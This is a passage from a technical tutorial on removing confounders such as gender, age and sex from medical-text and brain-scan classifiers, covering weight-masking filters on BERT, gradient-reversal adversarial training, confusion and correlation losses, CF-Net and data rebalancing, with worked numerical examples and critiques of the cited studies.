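| 8 | 0.07 | 0.04 | Dementia |
| 9 | 0.04 | 0.02 | Neither |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.06 | Gender |

The intersection mask zeroes weights 3 and 5, which changed a lot in both copies. The difference mask zeroes 7 and 10, which changed a lot only in the gender copy. The union mask zeroes all four, which make up the gender copy's whole list. Despite its name, it leaves out 2 and 8, which are only on the other copy's list.

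The share of weights that a mask removes therefore differs from k. If the two lists overlapped only by chance, k would have to be about 32 for an intersection mask to remove 10% of the weights, because 0.32 × 0.32 is about 0.10. The difference mask can shrink as k rises, since at k = 100 both lists contain every weight and the difference is empty. In the experiments, the difference mask was largest when k was around 40.

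Both filters set weights to zero, which removes more than fine-tuning added. Sheng and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 with AdamW, a version of the Adam training rule, so a thousand updates in the same direction would move a weight by roughly 0.01. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.050 to 0.055, setting it to zero also removes the 0.050 that came from pretraining. This matters particularly for the difference mask, since its weights changed relatively little when the model was trained on dementia. Restoring the pretrained value would undo only the change from fine-tuning, but Sheng and colleagues did not test this.

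### Two corpora and an adjustable gender ratio

The experiments use two collections of English transcripts. DementiaBank contains descriptions of the "Cookie Theft" picture from a test of language disorders. Sheng and colleagues kept one transcript from each of 290 people. The Carolinas Conversation Collection contains interviews about health and life history, and they used 394 interviews with 70 people.

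They first compared BERT's performance on women and men. The average difference in AUPRC was 0.055 on DementiaBank and 0.152 on the interviews. After they balanced the data, the differences were 0.068 and 0.102. They take this as evidence of confounding, but the evidence is weak because the task could be harder for one gender even if the network didn't use gender.

The main experiments test for confounding more directly by changing the ratio α, here the dementia rate among women divided by the rate among men. This design comes from *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023), a study of clinical notes. In every setting, women and dementia cases each make up half of the examples. The classifier is trained at one value of α (0.2, 0.33, 1, 3 or 5) and tested at its reciprocal. Each setting has 480 training, 120 validation and 150 test examples.

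DementiaBank is too small to supply these numbers without repeating transcripts. The table shows results for training with α = 0.2 and testing with α = 5.

| Group | Different transcripts available | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy women | 57 | 200 | About 12 |
| Women with dementia | 126 | 40 | About 63 |
| Healthy men | 41 | 40 | About 63 |
| Men with dementia | 66 | 200 | About 12 |

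The 200 training examples of healthy women come from at most 57 transcripts, so each transcript appears three or four times on average. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that the duplicates may weaken their findings. They don't say whether the same transcript could appear in both the training and test sets, or whether they kept all of one person's interviews in the same set. If the sets shared transcripts or speakers, the network could have scored well by recognizing them.

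### Effects on accuracy and on the gender gap

Masking only the head was not enough to correct the confounding. When the Extended Confounding Filter also masked the upper layers, the classifier detected dementia about as well as before, and in some settings better. Its performance clearly dropped only when the filter masked the lower layers too.

The embedding matrix was especially sensitive, and removing even a small share of its weights changed performance drastically. This may be because the filter's highest-scoring weights belong almost entirely to words the speakers used. Each token has its own row in the matrix, and training hardly changes the rows of tokens that never occur in the transcripts. Fifteen percent of the matrix equals about 4,500 complete rows, which is probably more than the number of different tokens in a few hundred descriptions of one picture. The mask could therefore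 erase most of the vocabulary the classifier needs.

For the Dual Filter, Sheng and colleagues highlight the DementiaBank result at a training α of 0.2. An intersection mask that removed 10% of the weights reduced the gap between women's and men's false positive rates from 0.22 to 0.03, while AUPRC fell only from 0.82 to 0.80. The false positive rate is the share of healthy people whom the classifier labels as having dementia. (An earlier version of the paper gives the starting AUPRC as 0.83 and the starting gap as 0.23.) The intersection and difference masks generally preserved accuracy better than the Extended Confounding Filter, while the union mask did about as well or slightly worse.

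The gap shrinks a lot for a small loss of accuracy, but this result is uncertain because a test set has only about 12 healthy women. One extra false positive among them raises the women's false positive rate by eight percentage points, and the original gap of 0.22 corresponds to fewer than three women.

The gap can also shrink without any change in how the network uses gender. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 10% of healthy women and 32% of healthy men. If a mask lowers everyone's estimated probability of dementia, these rates might fall to 1% and 4%. The gap would shrink from 22 percentage points to 3, although healthy men would still be more likely to be wrongly flagged. AUPRC wouldn't reveal the shift, because it depends only on how the classifier ranks people. Reporting both false positive rates at a threshold where the overall rate matches the original network's would rule this out.

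Sheng and colleagues also found that both filters substantially reduced the difference between the average predictions for women and men on a test set with equal dementia rates. This supports their conclusion, although a mask that weakened all predictions could have the same effect. Like Wang and colleagues, they did not compare their masks with random ones of the same size.

They also didn't train an attacker to predict gender from the masked network's representation. Unlike the original filter, these methods change the encoder, so they could reduce leakage. But a smaller gap in error rates doesn't show that they did.

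Sheng and colleagues tested whether the same weights serve both tasks by comparing the 15% of weights in each matrix that changed most for dementia with the 15% that changed most for gender. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of weights in both sets by the number in either. In the lower layers, the overlap was greatest in the attention matrices, especially W_V and W_O. In the higher layers, it grew in the feed-forward matrices and jumped at layer 12. Sheng and colleagues suggest that dementia and gender information are entangled in these weights. However, some weights may change a lot regardless of the task, and fine-tuning a third copy of the model on an unrelated label would show how many.

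### Comparison with adapters

Sheng and colleagues compared their filters with two methods that add small trainable modules to a network. The first, ModDiffy, learns a sparse set of weight changes that users can switch on or off. Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues introduced it in *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks* (2022). The second, ConGater, from *Effective Controllable Bias Mitigation for Classification and Retrieval using Gate Adapters* (2024), adds gates with adjustable strength.

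All the methods were trained at α = 3 and tested at α = 1/3. The Dual Filter's difference mask gave the best combination of AUPRC and false positive gap on DementiaBank, and the Extended Confounding Filter did best on the interviews. Both beat the adapters and the original filter.

The comparison favors the filters in two ways. Sheng and colleagues ran the adapters with their default configurations and five values of one setting, but tried the Dual Filter with three masks and up to 60 values of k. With so many candidates and only 150 test examples, some will look good by luck. The adapters may also need more data than the 480 training examples used here, since Hauzenberger and colleagues developed ModDiffy on datasets of about 62,000 to 430,000 items. The results are encouraging for small medical datasets, but they don't show that masking is better in general.

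### Other work on masks

Sheng and colleagues tested only BERT-base, but other researchers have tried related methods on larger models. In *Breaking Down Bias* (2025), Ma, Salinas and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, what price to offer a seller. It suggested prices that were on average 0.59 standard deviations lower when the seller's name was typical of Black Americans than when it was typical of white Americans.

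Their method resembles the difference mask. It removes neurons (single units within a layer) that rank among the most influential for Black names but not for white names. A mask fitted to the same product nearly eliminated the difference, leaving 0.07 in the opposite direction. Masks fitted to other products left 0.20 of the original difference, and masks from other situations, such as financial decisions, left 0.37. A mask that works on picture descriptions may therefore work less well on interviews.

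The scores in both dementia filters also have no sign, so a larger mask may undo the benefit of a smaller one. This happened in *Fairness Pruning* (Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López, 2026), which also used unsigned scores, ranking neurons by how strongly they responded when a prompt changed from one demographic group to another. In Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller model, removing the top five neurons for religion lowered a measure of stereotyped answers from 5.33% to 3.67%, but removing the top 40 raised it to 6.67%. Martra and colleagues explain that the ranking mixes neurons that increase the bias with others that reduce it.

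In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026) learn the mask instead of deriving it from a ranking. They freeze the trained network, give every neuron a switch, and train the switches to keep the target predictable while making the unwanted attribute harder to predict. Training gives more weight to examples that go against the usual association.

They tested this on images of digits in which the background color matched the digit 99% of the time in training. Accuracy on images without this association rose from 88.9% to 96.1%. Random pruning lowered accuracy, so the choice of neurons mattered. Most of the gain, however, came from reweighting the examples. Learning the mask with reweighting alone gave 96.0%, while only penalizing color information gave 91.1%. Masking reduced an attacker's accuracy at identifying the color from 97.6% to 82.1%, still far above the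 10% expected from guessing.

De Moura Matos and colleagues also applied the method to a BERT classifier for toxic comments. Accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 59.6% to 80.4% when they used a validation set to choose the best mask, but only to 67.9% when they used the final mask from training. More than half of the improvement therefore depended on having suitable data to choose the mask.

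Two other methods focus on what fine-tuning adds. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) subtract the pretrained weights from the fine-tuned ones, split the difference into components, and keep only the largest. Across three models and four datasets, this reduced accuracy gaps between groups by 23% to 68%, while overall accuracy fell by less than two points. The calculation needs no confounder labels, but Sun and Troitskii picked the best cutoff for each model and dataset by looking at the group gap, which requires group labels.

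*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes restricting the fine-tuning updates so that they can't increase the model's reliance on an unwanted factor, while leaving the pretrained information about that factor in place. This could suit dementia detection, where gender is a confounder, because the features that reveal a speaker's gender may also help the model interpret the speech.

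### Choosing the layers and the masking ratio

The validation data matter most. Sheng and colleagues used validation data with the same α as the training set, so a network that relied on gender would still have scored well. A better validation set would have the same dementia rate in both genders, or include several ratios, with enough different people in the rarest group to measure its error rate. The final test should use people who are not in the validation set.

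A reasonable way to apply the Extended Confounding Filter is to start with the top layers and mask 5% of each matrix. In some settings, Sheng and colleagues found that masking 5% reduced the false positive gap considerably, while at 25% and 35% AUPRC dropped sharply once the filter covered several layers. The user can then add lower layers one at a time and stop when the gap no longer shrinks or the loss of accuracy becomes unacceptable. It is best not to mask the embedding matrix.

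The two filters' masking percentages are not directly comparable. Masking 15% of each matrix in the top three layers removes only about 3% of BERT's weights, while a 15% Dual Filter mask removes five times as many.

The Dual Filter takes less compute to tune, because two fine-tuning runs provide the scores for every mask and every k, while the Extended Confounding Filter needs a new run for each layer. The intersection and difference masks are both worth trying, since neither was consistently better. A user should increase k gradually and check the gap at every step, because it may start to grow again. Several random masks with the same number of zeros in each matrix should serve as a control.

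## Training the encoder to defeat a confounder predictor

Confounder filtering trains a network first and deletes weights afterwards. Adversarial training attaches a confounder predictor, called the adversary, to the encoder while it trains, and updates the encoder to make the adversary fail. The encoder learns to predict the target at the same time, so it can develop other features to replace the ones it loses, which deleting weights afterwards cannot do.

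### Following, recording or reversing the gradient

Both methods use the gradient of the confounder loss, which shows how each weight would have to change to predict the confounder better. In the formulas below, L_y is the loss on the target, L_c is the loss on the confounder, θ stands for the encoder's weights, μ is the step size, and λ is a positive number that sets how much the confounder loss counts. Researchers have used this gradient in three ways:

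- They follow it, so that the encoder learns both tasks: θ ← θ − μ(∂L_y/∂θ + λ ∂L_c/∂θ).
- They record how far it moves each weight and build a mask from the record, as in confounder filtering.
- They reverse it, so that the encoder learns the target and unlearns the confounder: θ ← θ − μ(∂L_y/∂θ − λ ∂L_c/∂θ).

In *Enlightening Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge of Confounding Factors*, Zhong and Ettinger (2016) trained the encoder to help the confounder predictor instead of defeating it. Their network identified ten types of military vehicle in radar images, where the same vehicle looks very different from different angles. They added a second head that predicted the angle, trained both heads together and then discarded the second one. Accuracy rose from 99.03% to 99.50%, reducing the errors in 5,378 test images from about 52 to 27. They explain that a network has to separate the effect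 of the angle from that of the vehicle type, and that angle labels help it do so.

The training and test images covered every angle, so the angle made the task harder but was not a shortcut. In the 80/20 population, where 80% of women and 20% of men have the disease, the same method would make the encoder represent sex more clearly, and the head could use that feature to predict disease. Reversing the gradient is appropriate when the head would otherwise use the confounder.

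### Domain-adversarial training

Gradient reversal comes from research on domain adaptation, the problem of making a classifier work on data from a different source than its training data. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, used labeled images from one source and unlabeled images from another, and trained an adversary to tell the sources apart. In one test, the labeled images were plain handwritten digits and the unlabeled ones were digits blended into color photographs. A network trained only on the plain digits recognized 57% of the blended ones. Adversarial training raised this to 81%, compared with 99% for a network trained on labeled blended digits. The method failed to improve accuracy when the unlabeled images were photographs of house numbers.

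*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, a longer paper by Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), explains the theory. Apart from sampling error, a classifier's error rate on the new source is at most the sum of its error rate on the original source, a distance between the two sources, and the combined error of the best single classifier for both. The distance depends on how well a classifier can tell the sources apart. If the best classifier for that task has error rate ε, an estimate of the distance is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 2 when the classifier separates the sources perfectly and 0 when it does no better than guessing.

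Adversarial training reduces the distance between the two sources but doesn't guarantee that one classifier will work on both. Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2015), in *Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks*, point out that making two sources look alike overall does not necessarily align their classes. For example, the encoder could give the threes in one source the same features as the eights in the other.

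To remove a confounder, a user replaces the source label with the confounder label, such as the patient's sex. With φ for the head's weights and ψ for the adversary's, the objective is

min over θ, φ and max over ψ of L_y(θ, φ) − λ L_c(θ, ψ)

The confounder loss has a minus sign, so the adversary maximizes the expression by predicting the confounder as well as it can. The encoder minimizes it by producing features that make the head's predictions more accurate and the adversary's less accurate. The goal of training is a saddle point, where neither side can improve its result by changing only its own weights.

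Standard software moves all weights in the direction that lowers a single loss, which doesn't fit an objective with a minimum and a maximum. Ganin and Lempitsky solved this with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. When the network makes predictions, the layer passes the representation on unchanged. When the software calculates slopes, working backwards from the loss, the layer multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ before it reaches the encoder. No ordinary function behaves in both ways, but a programmer can define the two rules separately. The rest of the training loop is standard:

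```
for each batch of inputs x, targets y and confounders c:
    h = encoder(x)
    loss_y = loss(head(h), y)
    loss_c = loss(adversary(reverse(h, λ)), c)
    calculate the gradient of loss_y + loss_c
    move every weight one step against its gradient
discard the adversary
```

### One update with numbers

Take ten patients from the 80/20 population: four women with the disease, one healthy woman, one man with the disease and four healthy men. The encoder receives two features for each patient. The first, x₁, is +1 if the scan shows signs of the disease and −1 if it doesn't, and in this example the signs are always right. The second, x₂, is +1 for a woman and −1 for a man. The representation is a single number:

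h = a·x₁ + b·x₂, with a = b = 0.5

The head gives the probability of disease as p = 1/(1 + e^(−wh)), and the adversary gives the probability that the patient is a woman as q = 1/(1 + e^(−vh)). Both w and v are currently 1. The representation h is 1 for the women with the disease, 0 for the healthy woman and the man with the disease, and −1 for the healthy men. Both p and q are therefore 0.73 when h is 1, 0.5 when h is 0, and 0.27 when h is −1.

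The slope of the target loss for a is the average of (p − y)·w·x₁ over the ten patients. The four groups, in the same order, contribute −0.1076 − 0.05 − 0.05 − 0.1076 = −0.315. The slope of the confounder loss for a is the average of (q − c)·v·x₁, and the slopes for b use x₂ instead of x₁. With a step size of 0.1 and λ = 1, one update gives these results:

| | Disease signs (a) | Sex (b) |
|---|---|---|
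| Slope of the target loss | −0.315 | −0.115 |
| Slope of the confounder loss | −0.115 | −0.315 |
| New weight, target loss only | 0.532 | 0.512 |
| New weight, confounder gradient followed | 0.543 | 0.543 |
| New weight, confounder gradient reversed | 0.520 | 0.480 |

Ordinary training increases the weight on sex because sex helps to predict the disease. Reversal instead decreases it from 0.5 to 0.5 − 0.1 × (−0.115 + 0.315) = 0.480. The same step raises the adversary's v from 1 to about 1.02, which makes it better at predicting sex from the information that remains, so the encoder has to keep adjusting.

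Reversal also slows the growth of the weight on the disease signs, from 0.532 to 0.520. The signs are a legitimate feature, but they help the adversary predict the patient's sex because more women are ill. Aiming for marginal independence therefore penalizes their use.

Training the adversary only on healthy patients avoids that problem. These patients all have x₁ = −1, so the adversary cannot use the disease signs to tell the women from the men. If the adversary also has a constant term, set so that its average prediction is right for this group, the slope of the confounder loss with respect to a is zero. The update then gives 0.532 for the disease signs, the same as ordinary training, and 0.485 for sex.

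### Where to attach the adversary and how to train it

The reversed gradient reaches only the layers below the point where the adversary is attached. A natural place to attach it is the representation that the head reads, provided the head has no other connection to the input. Ganin and Lempitsky suggest choosing the place by comparing the average features of the two groups at each layer.

The adversary must be able to find the confounder information that the head could use, so the theory behind domain-adversarial training requires that it can represent every function the head can. Ganin and colleagues used an adversary with two hidden layers of 1,024 units in their larger image experiments, but they call the choice arbitrary. Small datasets need smaller adversaries, since a large one can memorize individual patients. *Bridging the Generalization Gap* (Liu, Kannan and colleagues, 2018) used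 an adversary with a single hidden layer of 20 units when training a model to detect cancer from DNA in the blood of 734 people.

An adversary that has learned nothing doesn't help train the encoder. In the numerical example, if v were zero, the slopes of the confounder loss for a and b would also be zero. Even a partly trained adversary gives a poor estimate of how much of the confounder is left. Ganin and colleagues update all the parts together, while Liu and colleagues update the adversary three times for each update of the target predictor.

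Ganin and colleagues also increase λ gradually, because the adversary's early gradients are mostly noise. If p is the share of training completed, they set

λ = 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1

This gives 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 at the halfway point. The schedule applies only to the encoder's update, so the adversary learns at full speed from the beginning. Noise can still make training unstable later. *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020), a paper on speech synthesis, describes how one unusual example can do this by producing a very large adversary gradient. It cites capping the gradient's size as the remedy.

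The final value of λ depends on the task. Ganin and Lempitsky found that adaptation tended to work when the network's error on the target was low and the adversary's error was high. Liu and colleagues similarly chose among their trained models by subtracting the confounder losses from the target loss on validation data. But an adversary that is too small or poorly trained can also have a high error, so it is safer to judge each λ with a newly trained attacker and with validation data in which the target and the confounder are unrelated.

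### An adversary can be wrong and still informative

The usual loss is cross-entropy for a categorical confounder and squared error for a continuous one, such as age. Neither has an upper limit, which is a problem when the encoder is trained to maximize the loss.

Suppose the adversary predicts that a person is a woman when h is positive. The encoder can flip the sign of h, so that women get negative values and the adversary gives them only a 2% probability of being women. The cross-entropy for each woman is then −ln 0.02 = 3.9, far above the 0.69 for a 50% probability. But the representation reveals sex as clearly as before, since reversing the adversary's predictions recovers it. At its next updates the adversary learns the new sign, the encoder can flip it again, and the cycle may keep repeating.

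A fully trained adversary would not make this mistake, because it could always do better by ignoring the representation and predicting the average rate. The problem arises when the encoder changes faster than the adversary can adapt. Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, demonstrated the circling in a small game with one weight each for the encoder, the adversary and the head. With the head's weight fixed at zero, the other two weights circled the solution without reaching it.

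Roy and Boddeti also give an example with three classes. If the first class is correct, an adversary that outputs probabilities of 0.33, 0.17 and 0.50 has the same cross-entropy as one that outputs 0.33 for each. The encoder is rewarded equally for both, although only the uneven output contains information about the confounder.

#### Confusion losses

Tzeng and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the encoder a different goal. Their adversary still minimizes cross-entropy, but the encoder minimizes a confusion loss, which compares the adversary's output with equal probabilities for all D classes:

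L_conf = −(1/D) Σ_d ln q_d

With two classes, the loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the adversary gives each class 50%. If it gives one class 2% and the other 98%, the loss is 1.97, whichever class is correct. The encoder therefore can't lower this loss by making the adversary confidently wrong. The two losses conflict, so training alternates between updating the adversary and updating the encoder, keeping the other fixed each time.

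*Turning a Blind Eye* (2018) applies this method to known spurious attributes, with a separate classifier and confusion loss for each. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021), on melanoma images, adds gradient reversal to the confusion loss.

Roy and Boddeti's encoder maximizes the entropy of the adversary's output, −Σ_d q_d ln q_d, which is also highest when all classes are equally likely. This removed the circling in their small game. The encoder's update doesn't need confounder labels, so it can include cases where the confounder wasn't recorded. In a test with photographs of 38 people lit from five directions, an attacker identified the lighting direction 40% of the time, compared with 57% after ordinary adversarial training. Both methods recognized 89% of the faces.

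*Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025) extends the idea to a representation with two parts, one for the target and one for a sensitive attribute. An adversary is trained to predict the target from the sensitive-attribute part, while the encoder is trained to push the adversary's output toward equal probabilities.

#### A squared-correlation loss

Continuous confounders such as age need a different solution. Adeli, Zhao and colleagues note in *Representation Learning with Statistical Independence to Mitigate Bias* that an encoder can raise the squared error without limit by shifting all the adversary's predictions. If three patients are 30, 50 and 70 years old and the adversary predicts 130, 150 and 170, the average squared error is 10,000, even though subtracting 100 from each prediction gives the patient's exact age.

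Their loss uses the correlation between the true values c and the adversary's predictions ĉ:

L_c = −corr²(c, ĉ)

The adversary is trained to raise the squared correlation toward 1, and the encoder is trained to lower it toward 0. Shifting the predictions, rescaling them, or flipping their sign doesn't change the squared correlation.

A correlation of zero normally rules out only a straight-line relationship. Adeli and colleagues prove a stronger result for an adversary that can learn any function of the representation F. One such function is E[c | F], the average confounder value among cases with that representation. If even this function has no covariance with c, then

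E[c · E[c | F]] = (E[c])²

The left side equals the average of E[c | F]², and the average of E[c | F] is E[c]. So the average square of E[c | F] equals the square of its average, which means its variance is zero. The average confounder value is therefore the same for every representation, which is called mean independence.

Mean independence allows the confounder's spread to vary with the representation. One representation could belong only to 50-year-olds and another to equal numbers of 30- and 70-year-olds, since both groups have an average age of 50. For a confounder with two values, such as sex, the average determines the whole distribution, so mean independence is full independence. In practice, the adversary can't learn every function, and the software calculates the correlation on small batches. In a batch of 64, even unrelated values have an average squared correlation of about 0.016.

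### CF-Net

Zhao and colleagues combined this loss with a restriction on the adversary's training cases. In their network, CF-Net (for "confounder-free"), the adversary is trained only on cases with one target value, or on a sample in which the target and the confounder are unrelated. The goal is conditional independence, so that features of the disease don't help the adversary predict age merely because the disease is more common among older people.

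For brain scans, the encoder reduces an image of 64 × 64 × 64 points to 4,096 features. The head and the adversary have two layers each, and λ is 1. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Update the encoder and the head to predict the target on a batch from the whole training set.
2. Hold the encoder fixed and update the adversary to predict the confounder on a batch from the restricted set.
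3. Hold the adversary fixed and update the encoder to reduce the squared correlation on a batch from the restricted set.

#### HIV and age

In the HIV study, the patients were older than the controls, and an ordinary network missed most of the younger patients. Zhao and colleagues trained the adversary to predict age among the healthy controls only, because their signs of aging reflect normal aging. HIV speeds up brain aging, so the same signs in a patient may be part of the disease.

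| | Ordinary network | CF-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, all participants | 71.6% | 74.1% |
| Balanced accuracy, age-matched subset | 68.4% | 74.2% |
| Younger patients identified | 36.3% | 62.7% |
| Older patients identified | 65.7% | 76.4% |
| Correlation between predicted and true age | 0.95 | 0.12 |

The age-matched subset has 122 patients and 122 controls with the same spread of ages, so relying on age doesn't help a network. CF-Net's advantage on this subset was statistically significant (p = 0.035), while the difference among all participants was not (p = 0.068). But CF-Net labeled more healthy people as patients than the ordinary network did. On the matched subset, 73% of the people it labeled as patients had HIV, compared with 84% for the ordinary network.

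The last row comes from a separate test, in which Zhao and colleagues froze each encoder, trained a new age predictor on its features and applied it to controls outside the training set. The drop from 0.95 to 0.12 is strong evidence that the encoder lost most of its information about normal aging, at least in a form that a predictor of this design can use. The test doesn't cover the patients, and CF-Net's training doesn't require their features to be independent of age. Full conditional independence would require an adversary for each group.

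#### Sex and puberty

The second experiment shows how much the choice of group can matter. The task was to identify the sex of 334 boys and 340 girls, aged 12 to 21, from brain scans. The boys and girls were about the same age, but the girls were further into puberty, with an average puberty score of 3.41 compared with 2.86 for the boys. Zhao and colleagues treated this score as the confounder. It is closer to a mediator, because sex affects the timing of puberty and puberty affects the brain. Removing it changes the question to whether boys' and girls' brains differ at the same stage of puberty.

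The table gives balanced accuracy for three versions of CF-Net and an ordinary network. The matched subset has 200 boys and 200 girls with the same distribution of puberty scores. The last column covers the participants in that subset who scored below 3.2.

| Adversary trained on | All participants | Matched subset | Earlier puberty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 90.3% | 87.3% | 79.5% |
| Boys and girls | 83.0% | 83.3% | 74.1% |
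| Girls only | 85.2% | 84.3% | 78.2% |
| Boys only | 88.8% | 88.5% | 87.8% |

The adversary trained on both sexes reduced accuracy everywhere. Puberty scores differ between boys and girls, so any feature that identifies a person's sex also helps to predict the score, and the encoder lost some of those features. Training the adversary only on girls avoided this conflict but still gave worse results than using no adversary. Training it only on boys lowered accuracy by 1.5 points among all participants but raised it by 8.3 points among those in earlier puberty, the only significant improvement over the ordinary network.

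Zhao and colleagues explain the difference by the range of scores. The boys covered the whole range, but few girls had low scores, so an adversary trained on girls had little chance to learn what early puberty looks like in a scan. The explanation is plausible, although the experiment compares only two groups. (The published figures for the boys-only version also don't fit together well. The share of people it labeled as girls who really were girls is 83.8% on the matched subset, but 88.4% in both the earlier and later halves.)

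These experiments suggest that the adversary's training group should include the full range of confounder values, with enough people at each end, because the adversary can't help remove a pattern that is missing from its training data. Within the group, the confounder should also have the effect that the user wants to remove, without the target altering that effect. Healthy controls suited the HIV study for this reason. If several groups qualify, the user can train a version of the model with each and compare them on validation data where the target and the confounder are unrelated.

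Adeli and colleagues recommend training the adversary on everyone when the target and the confounder are linked only because of how researchers collected the data. This fits poorly with the earlier analysis by Veitch and colleagues, which requires conditional independence when selection produced a purely spurious link. If the two variables are correlated in the training data for any reason, an adversary trained on everyone will penalize features of the target, so restricting or rebalancing the adversary's training set is the safer default.

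#### Bone age and sex

When the target is a continuous number, few cases share exactly the same value. Zhao and colleagues had this problem when they used a network to predict children's bone age from 12,611 hand X-rays. Bone age averaged 134.8 months for boys and 118.7 months for girls, and the ordinary network tended to predict higher ages for girls than for boys.

The adversary's training set consisted of images from children with bone ages between 75 and 175 months, which covered about 80% of the training images. Each ten-month interval included 1,000 boys and 1,000 girls, with some children used more than once, so sex and age were unrelated in this set of 20,000 images. The adversary was attached to a module that selects the relevant parts of the image. The layers below were left unchanged because they came from a network trained on ordinary photographs.

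The average error fell from 13.8 to 11.2 months, and the gap between boys and girls shrank. An adversary trained on all the children, without this balancing, left the error about the same as in the ordinary network. But balancing requires some overlap between the groups. Zhao and colleagues warn that if every patient is older than every control, no method is guaranteed to separate age from disease using the data alone.

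### Several confounders at once

Hospital data usually have more than one confounder. *Dual adversarial deconfounding autoencoder for joint batch-effects removal* (Cavinato, Massi and colleagues, 2023) used two adversaries, one to predict the hospital and one to predict the scanner, on measurements of 2,134 Hodgkin lymphoma lesions from two hospitals. The network learned to reconstruct the original measurements from a shorter representation, rather than to predict a diagnosis. Other models then used this representation as input.

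Before this treatment, a simple classifier identified the hospital and the scanner with 86% accuracy each. Afterwards, accuracy was 63% for the hospital and 33% for the scanner. One hospital had supplied 63% of the lesions, so the classifier did no better than always naming that hospital. ComBat, an established statistical method for removing differences between laboratories, reduced both figures about as much.

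Leming and Im (2025), in *Differential dementia detection from multimodal brain images in a real‐world dataset*, applied adversarial training to a much larger collection of 183,018 training images from 11,015 patients. Their network combines up to 14 brain images per patient, and its adversaries predict confounders such as age, sex, hospital site and type of scan. The encoder learns to make the adversary predict the most common category for every image. For instance, the adversary should classify PET scans as MRI scans, the most common type. A prediction that is the same for every image contains no information about the confounder, so this goal also avoids rewarding confident errors. Leming and Im matched patients by age within each training batch as an additional safeguard.

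On images from other hospitals, the AUROC for the neurodegenerative diseases ranged from 0.82 for Pick's disease to 0.94 for mild cognitive impairment. The Pick's figure is uncertain because the external test set had only nine patients with the disease. To test whether the images added information beyond the confounders, Leming and Im trained another model using only age, sex, ethnicity and technical details of the scan. The image-based network's AUROC was higher by 0.28 for Lewy body dementia, 0.22 for Pick's disease and 0.15 for vascular dementia. That comparison includes only images on which the network was confident, which probably overstates its performance.

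The network did much worse with only CT or PET scans than with MRI scans. Leming and Im think the adversary was partly responsible. Few patients had CT or PET scans alongside MRI, so having one of these scans was itself a likely sign of disease, and the adversary discouraged the network from using that sign. The network also had few such scans to learn from. The encoder may also have lost useful information, because making a PET scan resemble an MRI scan can remove details of the disease that only PET reveals.

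## Choosing between an adversary, rebalanced data and a dependence penalty

An adversary needs confounder labels during training, but several other methods can use those labels too. Rebalancing changes the training data so that the target and the confounder are unrelated. A dependence penalty makes the encoder keep information about the target and the confounder in separate parts of the representation. Metadata Normalization estimates how each feature varies with the confounder and subtracts that part. In a benchmark by Müller and Berens on chest X-rays, rebalancing alone did much better than a standard adversary. Adding a dependence penalty gave similar predictions but left less information about the confounder in the features.

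### Rebalancing the training data

There are three common ways to rebalance. Oversampling repeats cases from rare combinations of target and confounder, subsampling discards cases from common ones, and reweighting multiplies each case's loss by a weight. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, use the weight

u(y, c) = P(y) P(c) / P(y, c)

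To rebalance the data, each combination of target and confounder is weighted by the share of cases it would have if the two were unrelated, divided by its actual share. In the 80/20 population, half the patients are women and half have the disease, so each combination's share would be 0.25 if sex and disease were unrelated.

| Group | Patients | Weight | Weighted total | After oversampling | After subsampling |
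|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women with the disease | 400 | 0.25 / 0.4 = 0.625 | 250 | 400 | 100 |
| Healthy women | 100 | 0.25 / 0.1 = 2.5 | 250 | 400 | 100 |
| Men with the disease | 100 | 2.5 | 250 | 400 | 100 |
| Healthy men | 400 | 0.625 | 250 | 400 | 100 |

In the rebalanced data, the 800 patients who fit the pattern no longer outweigh the 200 who don't, so a weight on sex that starts at zero stays at zero, and the signs of the disease are as useful as before.

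Reweighting makes training less precise, because the 200 counterexamples (women without the disease and men with it) now carry half the total weight. A common estimate of the equivalent number of equally weighted patients is (Σu)²/Σu², where u is each patient's weight. For these 1,000 patients it is 640. If 95% of patients fitted the pattern instead of 80%, it would be only 190.

Reweighting can also fail in large networks. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) reports that the error in the worst-performing group rose with network size under reweighting but fell under subsampling. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, a large network with subsampling had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for a small network with reweighting, although their average errors were almost the same. Reweighting probably fails because a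 large network can memorize the rare cases, after which their loss is close to zero whatever their weight. Oversampling may have the same weakness, since repeating a case four times is much like giving it four times the weight.

Even so, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that rebalancing the data by subsampling or reweighting matched more elaborate methods, trained faster and had no extra settings to tune. They also found that group labels matter more for choosing between trained models than for training them.

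### Splitting the representation

Müller and Berens divide the representation into two parts, z₁ and z₂. One head predicts the target from z₁ and another predicts the confounder from z₂. Training minimizes

½(L_y + L_c) + λ D(z₁, z₂)

where D measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other. Both heads learn to predict correctly, and the penalty D is what keeps the confounder out of z₁. The benchmark compares three choices of D.

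**Distance correlation** is high when patients who are close together in z₁ are also close together in z₂. It starts from the distances between all pairs of the N patients in a batch, calculated separately in each part. After centering the two tables of distances so that every row and column averages zero, it combines their entries Aᵢⱼ and Bᵢⱼ:

dCov(z₁, z₂) = √(Σᵢⱼ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / N²)

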